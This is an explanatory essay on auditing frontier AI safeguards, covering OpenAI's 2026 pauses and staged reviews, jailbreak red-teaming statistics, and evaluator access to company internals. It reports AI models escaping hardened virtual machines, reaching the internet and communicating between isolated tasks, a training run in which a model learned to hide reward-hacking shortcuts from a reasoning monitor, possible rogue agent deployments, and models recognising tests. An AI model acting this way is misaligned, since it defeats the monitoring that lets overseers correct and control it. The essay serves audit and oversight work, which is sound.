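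### OpenAI's pause and its staged reviews

OpenAI stopped some of its internal work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) describes the first pause. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It examined each workload separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

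OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and internal use that involved tools. On August 7 it determined that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and it began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise the company expects them to pause the activity.

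An auditor could use timestamps to test this rule. Suppose the system raised 40 such alerts in a month, and staff dismissed 31 within half an hour and paused the activity in six other cases. The auditor would ask who let the remaining three continue, and why. The auditor would also read the 31 dismissals, since a tired engineer can meet the deadline by dismissing every alert as false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, so a team in a hurry has a reason to look for exceptions to monitoring.

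The new controls did not prevent another failure. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 until October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) adds that the pause also covered the use of those models with tools. In August the company had said that it was still moving workloads into better isolated environments, so an auditor that month could have found the plan sound but would have had no basis for saying that the isolation worked.

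Before resuming, OpenAI moved its frontier training to environments with no live internet connection. It then used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, and reported that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. In November the company divided its protections into three stages, for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before a model moves from one to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

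The staged reviews help an auditor because they require someone to make a decision at a definite point. Without them, a model can gradually go from a training experiment to a tool that hundreds of people use without anyone having to approve the change. In the invented case, 35 researchers were using the model before anyone had approved it. For each review, the auditor can ask for the test results, the safety case, the approvers' names and any conditions they set. A decision to restart after a pause deserves the same scrutiny as a first approval. The auditor would want to know which failures OpenAI's own tests had found by October 1, which ones it had fixed, and who accepted the rest.

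### The objection from business judgement

Companies can object that an auditor who asks whether an approval was reasonable is second-guessing management. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, normally don't replace directors' decisions with their own. Their rule is to presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that the decision served the company. Judges know less about the business than directors do, and a sensible risk can look foolish once it has gone wrong. Auditors likewise know less than the company about an unreleased model, and hindsight can distort their judgment when an audit follows an incident.

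An auditor may also be too cautious, because people will blame the auditor for a disaster but rarely for a delay. The FRONTIER Act bill could make this worse, because an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had assessed failed to keep risk acceptable, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections. An IVO would therefore be safest if it recommended many corrections.

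But the Delaware rule protects only informed decisions, so courts check whether directors informed themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's supreme court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the sale of the company after a two-hour meeting, without seeing the merger agreement. The court did not need to decide the right price. An auditor who finds that a committee never saw the sabotage results makes the same kind of criticism.

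The rule also governs disputes between directors and shareholders, who chose to invest and can sell their shares. The people a catastrophe would harm did not choose that risk, so there is less reason to defer to the company about how much of it they should bear. The auditor also leaves the decision to management. Under the bill, a developer could keep using a model after an unfavourable assessment unless the Secretary of Commerce ordered it to stop.

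The objection is strongest against an auditor whose only complaint is that they would have preferred less risk, and auditors can partly answer it by judging a decision on the facts available at the time. A harder problem is that engineers who expect an auditor to read their doubts may raise them only in conversation, and the company's lawyers may encourage this. An auditor who finds a risky approval with no recorded disagreement should therefore interview the people who ran the tests.

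## Testing whether safeguards work

People who approve a model for use usually rely on its safeguards, the technical measures meant to keep it from causing harm. The last difference Cooley lists between AI audits and older ones is that the developer has to show that its safeguards work. "Work" could mean that a safeguard exists, that it ran as the company described, or that it reduces harm, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

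Suppose a developer says it screens every request to its model for signs of work on biological weapons. An auditor can check that the filter exists by looking for it in the software that serves customers. Brundage and colleagues argue that investors, insurers and policymakers need reliable ways to detect when a promised safeguard is missing. The auditor can also check that the filter ran by comparing its log with the log of requests over several months, but it could run on every request and still let dangerous ones through.

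In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Staff were using the scanners, so an inspector who only checked that scanners were in place and in use might have approved every checkpoint.

Financial auditors consider a control's purpose when they test its design, but they can usually judge the design by reading it. They can see that requiring a second person to approve large payments makes theft harder without attempting a theft. A misuse filter is often a neural network, and an auditor can't tell from its code which requests it will miss, so the auditor has to measure this by testing the filter.

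A count of blocked answers only partly measures the harm prevented, because blocking an answer changes little if an attacker can get the same help from a textbook or another company's model. Filters also block legitimate users. If a model gets 10 million harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly stops 0.5% of them, it blocks 50,000 requests from students, doctors and others. This gives the developer a strong reason to make the filter less sensitive, so an auditor should test the setting that customers actually get and report false alarms as well as misses.

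### What a clean sample proves

The sample of 60 items in the PCAOB's example follows from a general rule. If a control fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all come up clean is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 5% needs a sample large enough that, at a true rate of 5%, a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time:

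0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The auditor therefore tests 59 items and can draw the conclusion only if none of them deviates. The required sample size is the same whether the control ran 5,000 times or 5 million, as long as the sample is a small part of the total.

The same reasoning gives a simple limit for any number of trials. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. With no failures in n independent trials, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that

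failure rate < 3 ÷ n (approximately)

If a safeguard doesn't fail in 3,000 trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. That limit allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular chatbot gets more than a million requests a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

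A financial auditor can often accept a control failure rate of up to 5% because other tests cover the same account and one missed approval usually involves a small sum. An AI developer cannot treat safeguard failures as small and interchangeable if a single dangerous answer could help someone build a weapon.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 100 dangerous requests and send each one 30 times, for 3,000 trials. If the model nearly always treats the same request the same way, they have learned little more than they would from 100 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. An auditor who reads "3,000 tests, no failures" in a developer's report should find out how many different requests the testers wrote and how much those requests differed.

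### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. Let D(x) be the share of ordinary requests that take the form x, and f(x) the chance that the safeguard fails on such a request. A random sample estimates

average failure rate = the sum of D(x) × f(x) over all x

An attacker looks for the request x that makes f(x) as large as possible, however rare that request is in ordinary use.

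For example, suppose one in 10 million ordinary requests takes a form that the filter always misses. A random sample of 3,000 requests has only a 0.03% chance of including one. But an attacker who discovers the form can use it to get past the filter every time and share it with others, even if the auditor found no failures in the sample.

Even without a discovery like this, an attacker can get past a safeguard through persistence. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance were 0.01%, an auditor's 3,000 attempts would all fail about 74% of the time, but someone who made 30,000 attempts would still have a 95% chance of getting through.

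*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains why asking more questions does not solve the problem. A model can receive so many possible inputs that testers must use rough rules to choose which to try. Tests that only send requests and read the answers have therefore proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks, inputs that get around a model's safeguards. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

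Financial auditors face opponents too. If a dishonest bookkeeper hides one false entry among 100,000, a random sample of 59 will include it about 0.06% of the time, so auditors also search for entries that look unusual. But a bookkeeper gets few chances to practise and may not learn for months whether the auditor noticed anything, whereas someone attacking a chatbot gets an answer within seconds and can use it to adjust the next attempt.

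### How testers attack a safeguard

Developers and auditors test safeguards with a red team, a group of people who simulate an attack. The team starts from a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they want and what access they have. The testers' skill and time should match the attacker's, because a weekend of testing by amateurs cannot show that a safeguard would stop a well-funded laboratory.

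Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards keep someone with a biology degree, but no special knowledge of AI, from getting serious help with a weapon. An auditor recruits five such people and gives each an ordinary customer account and 40 hours to work under secure conditions. Specialists write 20 dangerous tasks and keep them secret from the developer. Other specialists grade the answers without knowing which version of the model produced them. They count an answer as a failure of the safeguards only if it would really help an attacker, because a model can comply but give a wrong answer, or reveal something useful while refusing.

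The developer then repairs the safeguards, and the auditor tests them again. These are the invented results:

| Version of the model | Attack | Tasks with real help |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | Direct requests | 18 of 20 |
| Safeguards as sold | First team, 200 hours | 12 of 20 |
| Repaired safeguards | First team's attacks, replayed | 1 of 20 |
| Repaired safeguards | New attacks by a second team, 200 hours | 9 of 20 |

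The test without safeguards provides the baseline. Here the safeguards cut the successes by a third, to 12. If the unprotected model had also helped with only 12 tasks, the safeguards would have achieved nothing.

The repair did much better against the replayed attacks than against the second team's new ones. If it had no effect on new attacks, and their true success rate were still 60%, a second team would succeed on nine or fewer tasks about 13% of the time by chance. The auditor can report that the developer blocked the attacks it knew about, but has only weak evidence that the safeguards are better in general. Casper and colleagues warn that training a model on its failures can leave the underlying problem in place or create new ones.

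Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of only validating the ones a company has chosen. They also want auditors to make sure that a test measures what it is supposed to measure and resembles real conditions. Real conditions are difficult to reproduce when a company has several layers of protection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report on one of its models, covers measures in training, safeguards that operate while the model answers, and monitoring and enforcement against accounts after launch. If a developer exempts the red team from account bans so that its work can continue, the testers may do better than a real attacker who loses an account after 50 suspicious requests, or worse than one who opens new accounts and keeps going for a year.

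Auditors can test each layer of safeguards separately to find which one failed, then test all the layers together to find what reaches the attacker. Multiplying the separate failure rates would understate the risk if requests that get past the model also tend to get past the filter.

### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs a red team of this kind. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert took about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later system. A universal jailbreak is one technique that overrides the safeguards across a range of harmful requests and makes the model comply at a high rate.

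Davies (2025), the leader of AISI's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak a system had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours in half a year, which is a large improvement. However, AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have failed all of them and missed the improvement.

The protection was also very uneven. Davies reported that breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection varied between companies. An auditor therefore cannot test a model's defences against one danger and assume that its defences against other dangers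 are equally good.

The auditor also cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected. Davies found that differences in models' scores on capability benchmarks accounted for less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies concluded that gains in resistance came from engineering investment rather than greater intelligence. If that is right, a developer could release a much more capable model with weaker safeguards than its last one because it spent less effort on them.

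The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, described how the red team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. That time is not directly comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse, because the type of harm was different.

AISI shares its findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. Its joint biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and AISI says its work with developers has led to concrete mitigations. Finding and fixing so many flaws is good evidence that red teams improve safeguards, but weaker evidence that the repaired safeguards are good enough, because nobody knows how many flaws the testers missed.

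### How much an hour of resistance is worth

Measuring protection by the time it takes to defeat it is an old idea. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing company, rates some burglary-resistant safes by whether they withstand 15 or 30 minutes of attack with specified tools. A bank can use this rating because it knows roughly how soon a guard will respond to the alarm. But a burglar has to spend those 30 minutes on every safe, while the first person to find a universal jailbreak can publish it, and others can then use it in seconds. For a chatbot, seven hours is therefore only the time the first break-in takes, and the effort needed for later ones depends on how fast the developer notices and repairs the flaw.

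A single attack also gives a very imprecise estimate of the average time an attack takes. If a red team is equally likely to succeed in any hour that it keeps working, one success after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. If ten independent teams took seven hours on average, the range would narrow to between four and 15 hours. A 40-fold difference is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but a rise from five hours to seven, based on one attack on each version, would be almost no evidence of one.

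If a red team never succeeds, the auditor can adapt the 3 ÷ n rule by counting hours instead of trials. After 200 hours without a success, the auditor can be 95% confident that similar testers would succeed less than three times per 200 hours, or about once every 67 hours. Ten people working full-time would get through 67 hours in a day. The calculation also assumes that the chance of success stays constant. Attackers learn as they go, and may benefit from techniques that others publish after the test, so the real upper limit on their success rate is higher.

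No accepted standard sets how many hours a safeguard should withstand attack. If a developer's framework commits it to 200 hours of testing but no particular result, the developer can comply even if testers get past the safeguards on the first day. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, an IVO would have to judge whether seven hours of resistance, or 700, was adequate for a given model.

### A measured improvement that hid a failure

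Some safeguards are meant to catch the model itself misbehaving. Developers often monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's Argon report describes a training run that made this monitoring less effective while one measure appeared to improve.

Google analysed a training run to estimate the effect of training that puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). As training went on, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Someone who saw only this figure might have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

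Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the explanation that pressure on the model's reasoning had taught it not to mention its shortcuts.

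A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned and missed all the others would have caught 88.8% of shortcuts at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260 for example, the number missed would have grown from 112 to about 459.

On the same assumption, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, or 10%, far less than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms. The two measures count different things, and the model may have discussed each shortcut more briefly. An auditor should therefore check what a percentage counts before treating it as a change in behaviour.

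The auditor could also check something that the training did not directly reward or penalise. In this case, that would mean examining the solutions, for instance by running them against tests the model had never seen. Similarly, if a factory pays bonuses to teams that report few injuries, an inspector checking whether it has become safer should look at hospital visits as well as injury reports.

The run was small, so production models may not change by the same amounts. But the result helps explain why METR pressed Anthropic in 2025 about how much training had affected its model's written reasoning. An auditor who checks only that the monitor exists and runs on every session would find nothing wrong, even as the monitor became much less useful.

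### What SOC 2 and penetration tests already do

AI audits differ less from established audits here than Cooley's list suggests. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers whether controls operated over a period, and penetration testers act as attackers. A company that buys both gets evidence about whether its defences exist, operate and work. For example, an accountant might establish that staff needed a second login code for the whole year, and a penetration tester might then show that an intruder could get in without one.

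Ordinary software is often easier to repair than an AI model. A programmer can find the faulty code, change it and explain why the attack no longer works. The tester then repeats the attack, tries some variations and can reasonably consider the flaw fixed. Developers can seldom trace an AI model's failure to one line of code, so they have less basis to predict which other attacks a repair will stop.

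Even this difference has exceptions. Penetration testers sometimes send employees fake emails to see who gives away a password. Employees respond to ordinary language, react differently from day to day, and can learn to spot one trick without getting much better at spotting the next. Testing a chatbot's safeguards is similar. Companies usually train their staff but assume that somebody will eventually be fooled, so they limit what a stolen password can do. This approach is also useful for AI.

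A penetration tester can usually prove how serious a break-in was. Copying a harmless test file from the payroll database, for example, shows that a criminal could have reached the database too. An AI red team can obtain what looks like dangerous advice on weapons, but it cannot safely build the weapon to find out if the advice works. Specialists have to judge how useful the advice would have been, and they may disagree. Testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks is closer to penetration testing, because testers can run the model's code against an isolated copy of a real system.

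An AI auditor who reports that a safeguard reduces harm has to attack the safeguard, as a penetration tester would, and use the results to support a conclusion that others can rely on, as a financial auditor would.

### The AICPA and AIUC offering

Accountants have begun to sell such a combination. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which is responsible for the SOC 2 criteria, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies, audits and insures AI agents. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

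The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that it combines established assurance practices with technical tests of agents, repeated every quarter as risks change. Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells such work, and calls the offering a promising step. But she warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if an assessment leaves out major risks.

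AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and impact on society. Schellman says that under its partnership with AIUC, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence and writes detailed reports. The tests put the agent through thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

If a company sells an agent that handles refunds, the SOC 2 accountant could check that the company limited the agent's access to customer accounts throughout the year. The AIUC-1 tests could then show whether a hostile customer can persuade the agent to pay refunds it shouldn't. If the agent passed 3,000 independent scenarios, the 3 ÷ n rule would put its failure rate on similar scenarios below about 0.1%. If it passed 3,000 new scenarios each quarter and had not changed, the limit after a year would be 0.025%. Repeating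 the same scenarios could show whether an update had broken something, but would not lower the limit in the same way.

These figures would not cover a new kind of attack that a customer invented, or another agent that the company had left out of the certification. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company has some freedom to choose what to submit.

The offering is for businesses that sell or use agents, and its criteria were not written for deciding whether a frontier model's catastrophic risk is acceptable. A frontier auditor could also combine a controls examination with repeated attacks, but would have more trouble finding suitable scenarios. Refund agents make mistakes often enough that testers can base realistic attacks on past errors. For a biological attack carried out with a model's help, testers have to rely on expert opinion about how one might happen.

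## What evidence the auditor can get and how far it can be trusted

In 1938, investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had checked the paperwork for its stock without visiting the warehouses, and had not written to the customers who supposedly owed the company money. The accounting profession responded by making warehouse visits and letters to customers a normal part of an audit.

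Financial auditors generally trust evidence more when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider, or when they obtain it themselves, than when the company supplies it. To check a bank balance, for example, the auditor writes to the bank and has the reply sent straight to the audit firm. Even then, the reply can be forged. In 2003, Bank of America said a letter confirming €3.95 billion in an account of Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, was a forgery.

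An AI auditor has fewer third parties to ask for evidence than a financial auditor does. The developer holds the model, the training records, the usage logs and often the computers that run the auditor's tests. Most financial audit procedures have an equivalent in AI audits, but it usually depends on something the developer controls.

| Procedure | Financial audit | Closest equivalent in an AI audit | What the AI auditor still depends on |
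|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A bank confirms a balance | A cloud provider confirms how much computing time it sold the developer | The developer's records of what the computers were doing |
| Physical inspection | The auditor counts stock | The auditor lists every model on the company's machines | Access to all of the machines |
| Recalculation | The auditor recomputes interest on a loan | The auditor reruns a capability test | The developer supplying the right version of the model |
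| Observation | The auditor watches staff receive a delivery | The auditor watches staff review an alert | Staff doing the same on other days |

### What computing records can confirm

Computing time is one of the few things an outsider can confirm. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer has secretly trained a model above the Illinois threshold of 10^26 operations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training run needs

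10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

A developer with 50,000 chips has about 438 million chip-hours a year. The hidden run would use 16% of them, and the auditor would almost certainly notice it when comparing the cloud provider's bills with the developer's list of projects. With a million chips, the same run would use only 0.8%, and ordinary gaps from repairs and crashed jobs could easily be larger. The auditor would then need records of individual jobs, which only the developer has. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of reconciliation compute accounting. They consider it technically hard and expect less thorough audits to take a company's claims about its computing on trust.

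Other outsiders can help answer particular questions. An organisation that a model has broken into can supply its own logs of the attack, and contractors can describe the work they did. But they know only about the events that involved them.

### Kinds of access to a model

In 2024, Casper and colleagues distinguished four kinds of auditor access, and Brundage and colleagues still use these distinctions. With black-box access, the auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor see everything inside the model, including its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

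| Access | What the auditor can do | A conclusion this could support |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run tests and try jailbreaks | "In 2,000 attempts, we did not get working attack code" |
| Grey-box | Also see how close the model came to a different answer | "The model refused, but nearly complied on 40 requests" |
| White-box | Also search for weaknesses with the model's own gradients, study its internal workings and retrain it | "After brief retraining, the model could do tasks it had failed before" |
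| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, internal test results and records of decisions, and question staff | "The company ran the test five times and reported all five results" |

Testing can be much faster with access to a model's internals, because the tester can use gradients. Suppose a tester wants to add 20 pieces of text to a dangerous request so that the model stops refusing it. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 pieces, there are 20 × 50,000 = 1 million ways to change one of them. A tester with black-box access would have to send a million requests to compare them all. A tester with white-box access can compute a gradient, which estimates in a single calculation how much each change would raise the chance of a dangerous answer, and then try only the few hundred most promising changes.

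Customers can't compute these gradients, so an auditor who relies on attacks found this way may overestimate what customers can do. Such attacks are more relevant to someone who has stolen the weights. Retraining the model also helps an auditor assess the threat from theft. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training a model on a small number of harmful examples removed nearly all of its safety training. An auditor who repeats this can test roughly the model a thief would have. Retraining can also reveal an ability that the model had but did not show in ordinary tests.

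Black-box testers also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. If only the filter blocks such requests, any employee who uses the model without it has no protection.

Outside-the-box access can settle questions that testing can't, and it requires neither gradients nor access to the model's weights. In 2025 METR learned from Anthropic's answers, not from querying the model, that training might have put pressure on the model's written reasoning. METR listed the private evidence for that review as existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

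### What evaluators could see by late 2026

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private model in which the auditor had more than black-box access and limited documents. Access has since improved a great deal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw written reasoning. They also shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI.

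METR used this evidence to assess whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it highly robust against the companies' attempts to find and stop it. An outsider querying the public models could not have reached that conclusion, because much of it depended on the companies' internal monitoring. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the pilot without METR disclosing that it had. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four named took part and withdrew.

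Evaluators have also attacked AI companies' internal safeguards directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar three-week test at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found a number of new vulnerabilities. These tests give stronger evidence than a company's description of its monitoring, because the testers produced the evidence themselves.

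The arrangement most like having a financial auditor on site began the same month. Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", and said it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person METR team received company equipment and workspace. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, cautioning that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

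Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need access of this kind throughout development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, because it happened much earlier. Apollo had an interest in arguing for such access, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its point about timing is still correct, because a test in the week before release cannot prevent something that happened months earlier.

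Better access doesn't always give an AI auditor a clear answer, whereas a financial auditor who finds the right bank statement usually knows what the balance was. After studying the speed of Anthropic's research for eleven weeks, METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

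Because access varies so much, two reports labeled audits can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor checked and how much the auditor accepted from the company without checking. The costs and dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Scope and duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Feasibility and cost |
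|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, for a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Achievable now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | Grey-box access; safety cases, samples of training logs, computing records, incident reports; interviews across the company | That the areas not sampled resemble those sampled, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Early to mid-2026, with investment; about $1 million or more |
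| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything the company does, over several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company and its hardware, continuously | Logs that reveal tampering; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks or broken well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment; several million dollars a year |

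Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January they called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The later dates they gave for reaching those levels depended on investment that might not happen. They also acknowledge that some other professions would not call an AAL-1 examination an audit.

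The scope widens at each level because an accurate finding about one system can be wrong for the company as a whole. A developer has many models, including research versions, versions customised for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the main chatbot has good safeguards but never see an internal agent that has none. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the computers that store the model weights exposed.

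METR's autumn study of Anthropic's research resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length, its interviews and its use of internal records. But it examined one question instead of the company's safety practices as a whole, so giving Anthropic an AAL-2 grade based on it would be misleading. METR also lacked the authority to examine anything it chose, which it would have under AAL-3.

### How the levels differ from reasonable and limited assurance

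Accountants' two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, however narrow. For example, an AI auditor could have reasonable assurance that a particular filter ran on at least 99% of requests in March without knowing anything else about the company. An AAL combines the audit's breadth, depth of access and resistance to deception in one grade, so it describes the auditor's work quite well but does not indicate how likely the conclusion is to be wrong. An audit report could give both an AAL and the level of assurance for each conclusion.

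The sample conclusion for AAL-1, the bottom of the scale, is that testers found no evidence of a danger, which has the same negative form as a limited assurance report in accounting. AAL-4, the top of the scale, has no real accounting equivalent. Financial auditors must plan their work to get reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material fraud, but their standards don't expect them to be experts in detecting forgeries. The standards also accept that a properly conducted audit can miss a fraud, especially if managers collude and forge documents. Brundage and colleagues took the idea behind AAL-4 partly from the verification of arms control treaties, where inspectors assume that the other side may cheat with the resources of a state. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need AAL-4 to check an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

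The same amount of evidence is worth less when a dishonest company chooses what the auditor sees. Suppose a developer runs 100 internal systems, five of which have no monitoring, and the auditor has time to examine ten. If the auditor picks the ten at random from a complete list, there is a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five, but if a dishonest company picks them, the chance is zero. The auditor would examine ten systems equally carefully in either case, and the reports might look identical.

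### When the company misleads its auditor

A company can cheat on a test even when the tester is honest. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised an official emissions test from readings such as speed and steering position. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

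The official laboratories had measured the emissions accurately, so running the same test more often would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable test equipment attached. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the deception to American regulators in September 2015.

An AI developer could do something similar by recognising the auditor's account and giving it a more cautious model or a stricter filter. The auditor can check for this much as with cars, by opening ordinary customer accounts under other names and comparing the results. Suppose the model supplied for the audit answers "yes" to a question in 620 of 1,000 attempts, and the one sold to customers does so in 550. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a seven-point gap would arise by chance in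 fewer than two of every 1,000 comparisons. The auditor could repeat this with many questions to build what Brundage and colleagues call a statistical signature of the model. A mismatch might have an innocent cause, such as different background instructions for customers, but the developer would have to explain it.

Selective reporting is harder to detect from outside. If a model has an even chance of passing a safety test each time, a developer that runs the test five times has a 97% chance of passing at least once, and could report only a passing run. An auditor who reruns the test once might well get a pass too. To catch this, the auditor needs the full list of test runs from the computing logs, compiled by someone other than the team that wrote the report.

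Financial auditors have had formal procedures for dealing with fraud for decades. Before the work starts, the audit team has to discuss how managers could falsify the accounts and hide the fraud. The team considers whether managers have a motive, an opportunity, and an attitude that would let them justify the fraud to themselves. It must normally presume a risk of fraud in how the company records its revenue. Auditors may also count stock at a warehouse without warning.

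An AI audit team could adopt most of this. It might presume a risk of deception in the test results closest to a threshold that would delay a release, because the developer has the most to gain there. It could also ask, on a day it chooses, for a list of every agent then running inside the company, which would be the equivalent of an unannounced stock count.

The law also supports financial auditors. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US rules have forbidden directors and officers of listed companies to mislead their auditors. Managers must also sign a letter confirming what they have told the auditor. The letter does not replace other evidence, but it makes lying riskier for the person who signs. A developer's written statements are more reliable evidence when false ones carry similar consequences. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the two lower levels to be much better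 at finding mistakes than deliberate fraud.

### When the model recognises the test

In the Volkswagen case, engineers deliberately wrote the cheating software, but an AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer intending or knowing it. An auditor could then interview every employee, read all their messages and find no sign of deception, because the staff would be telling the truth as they understood it.

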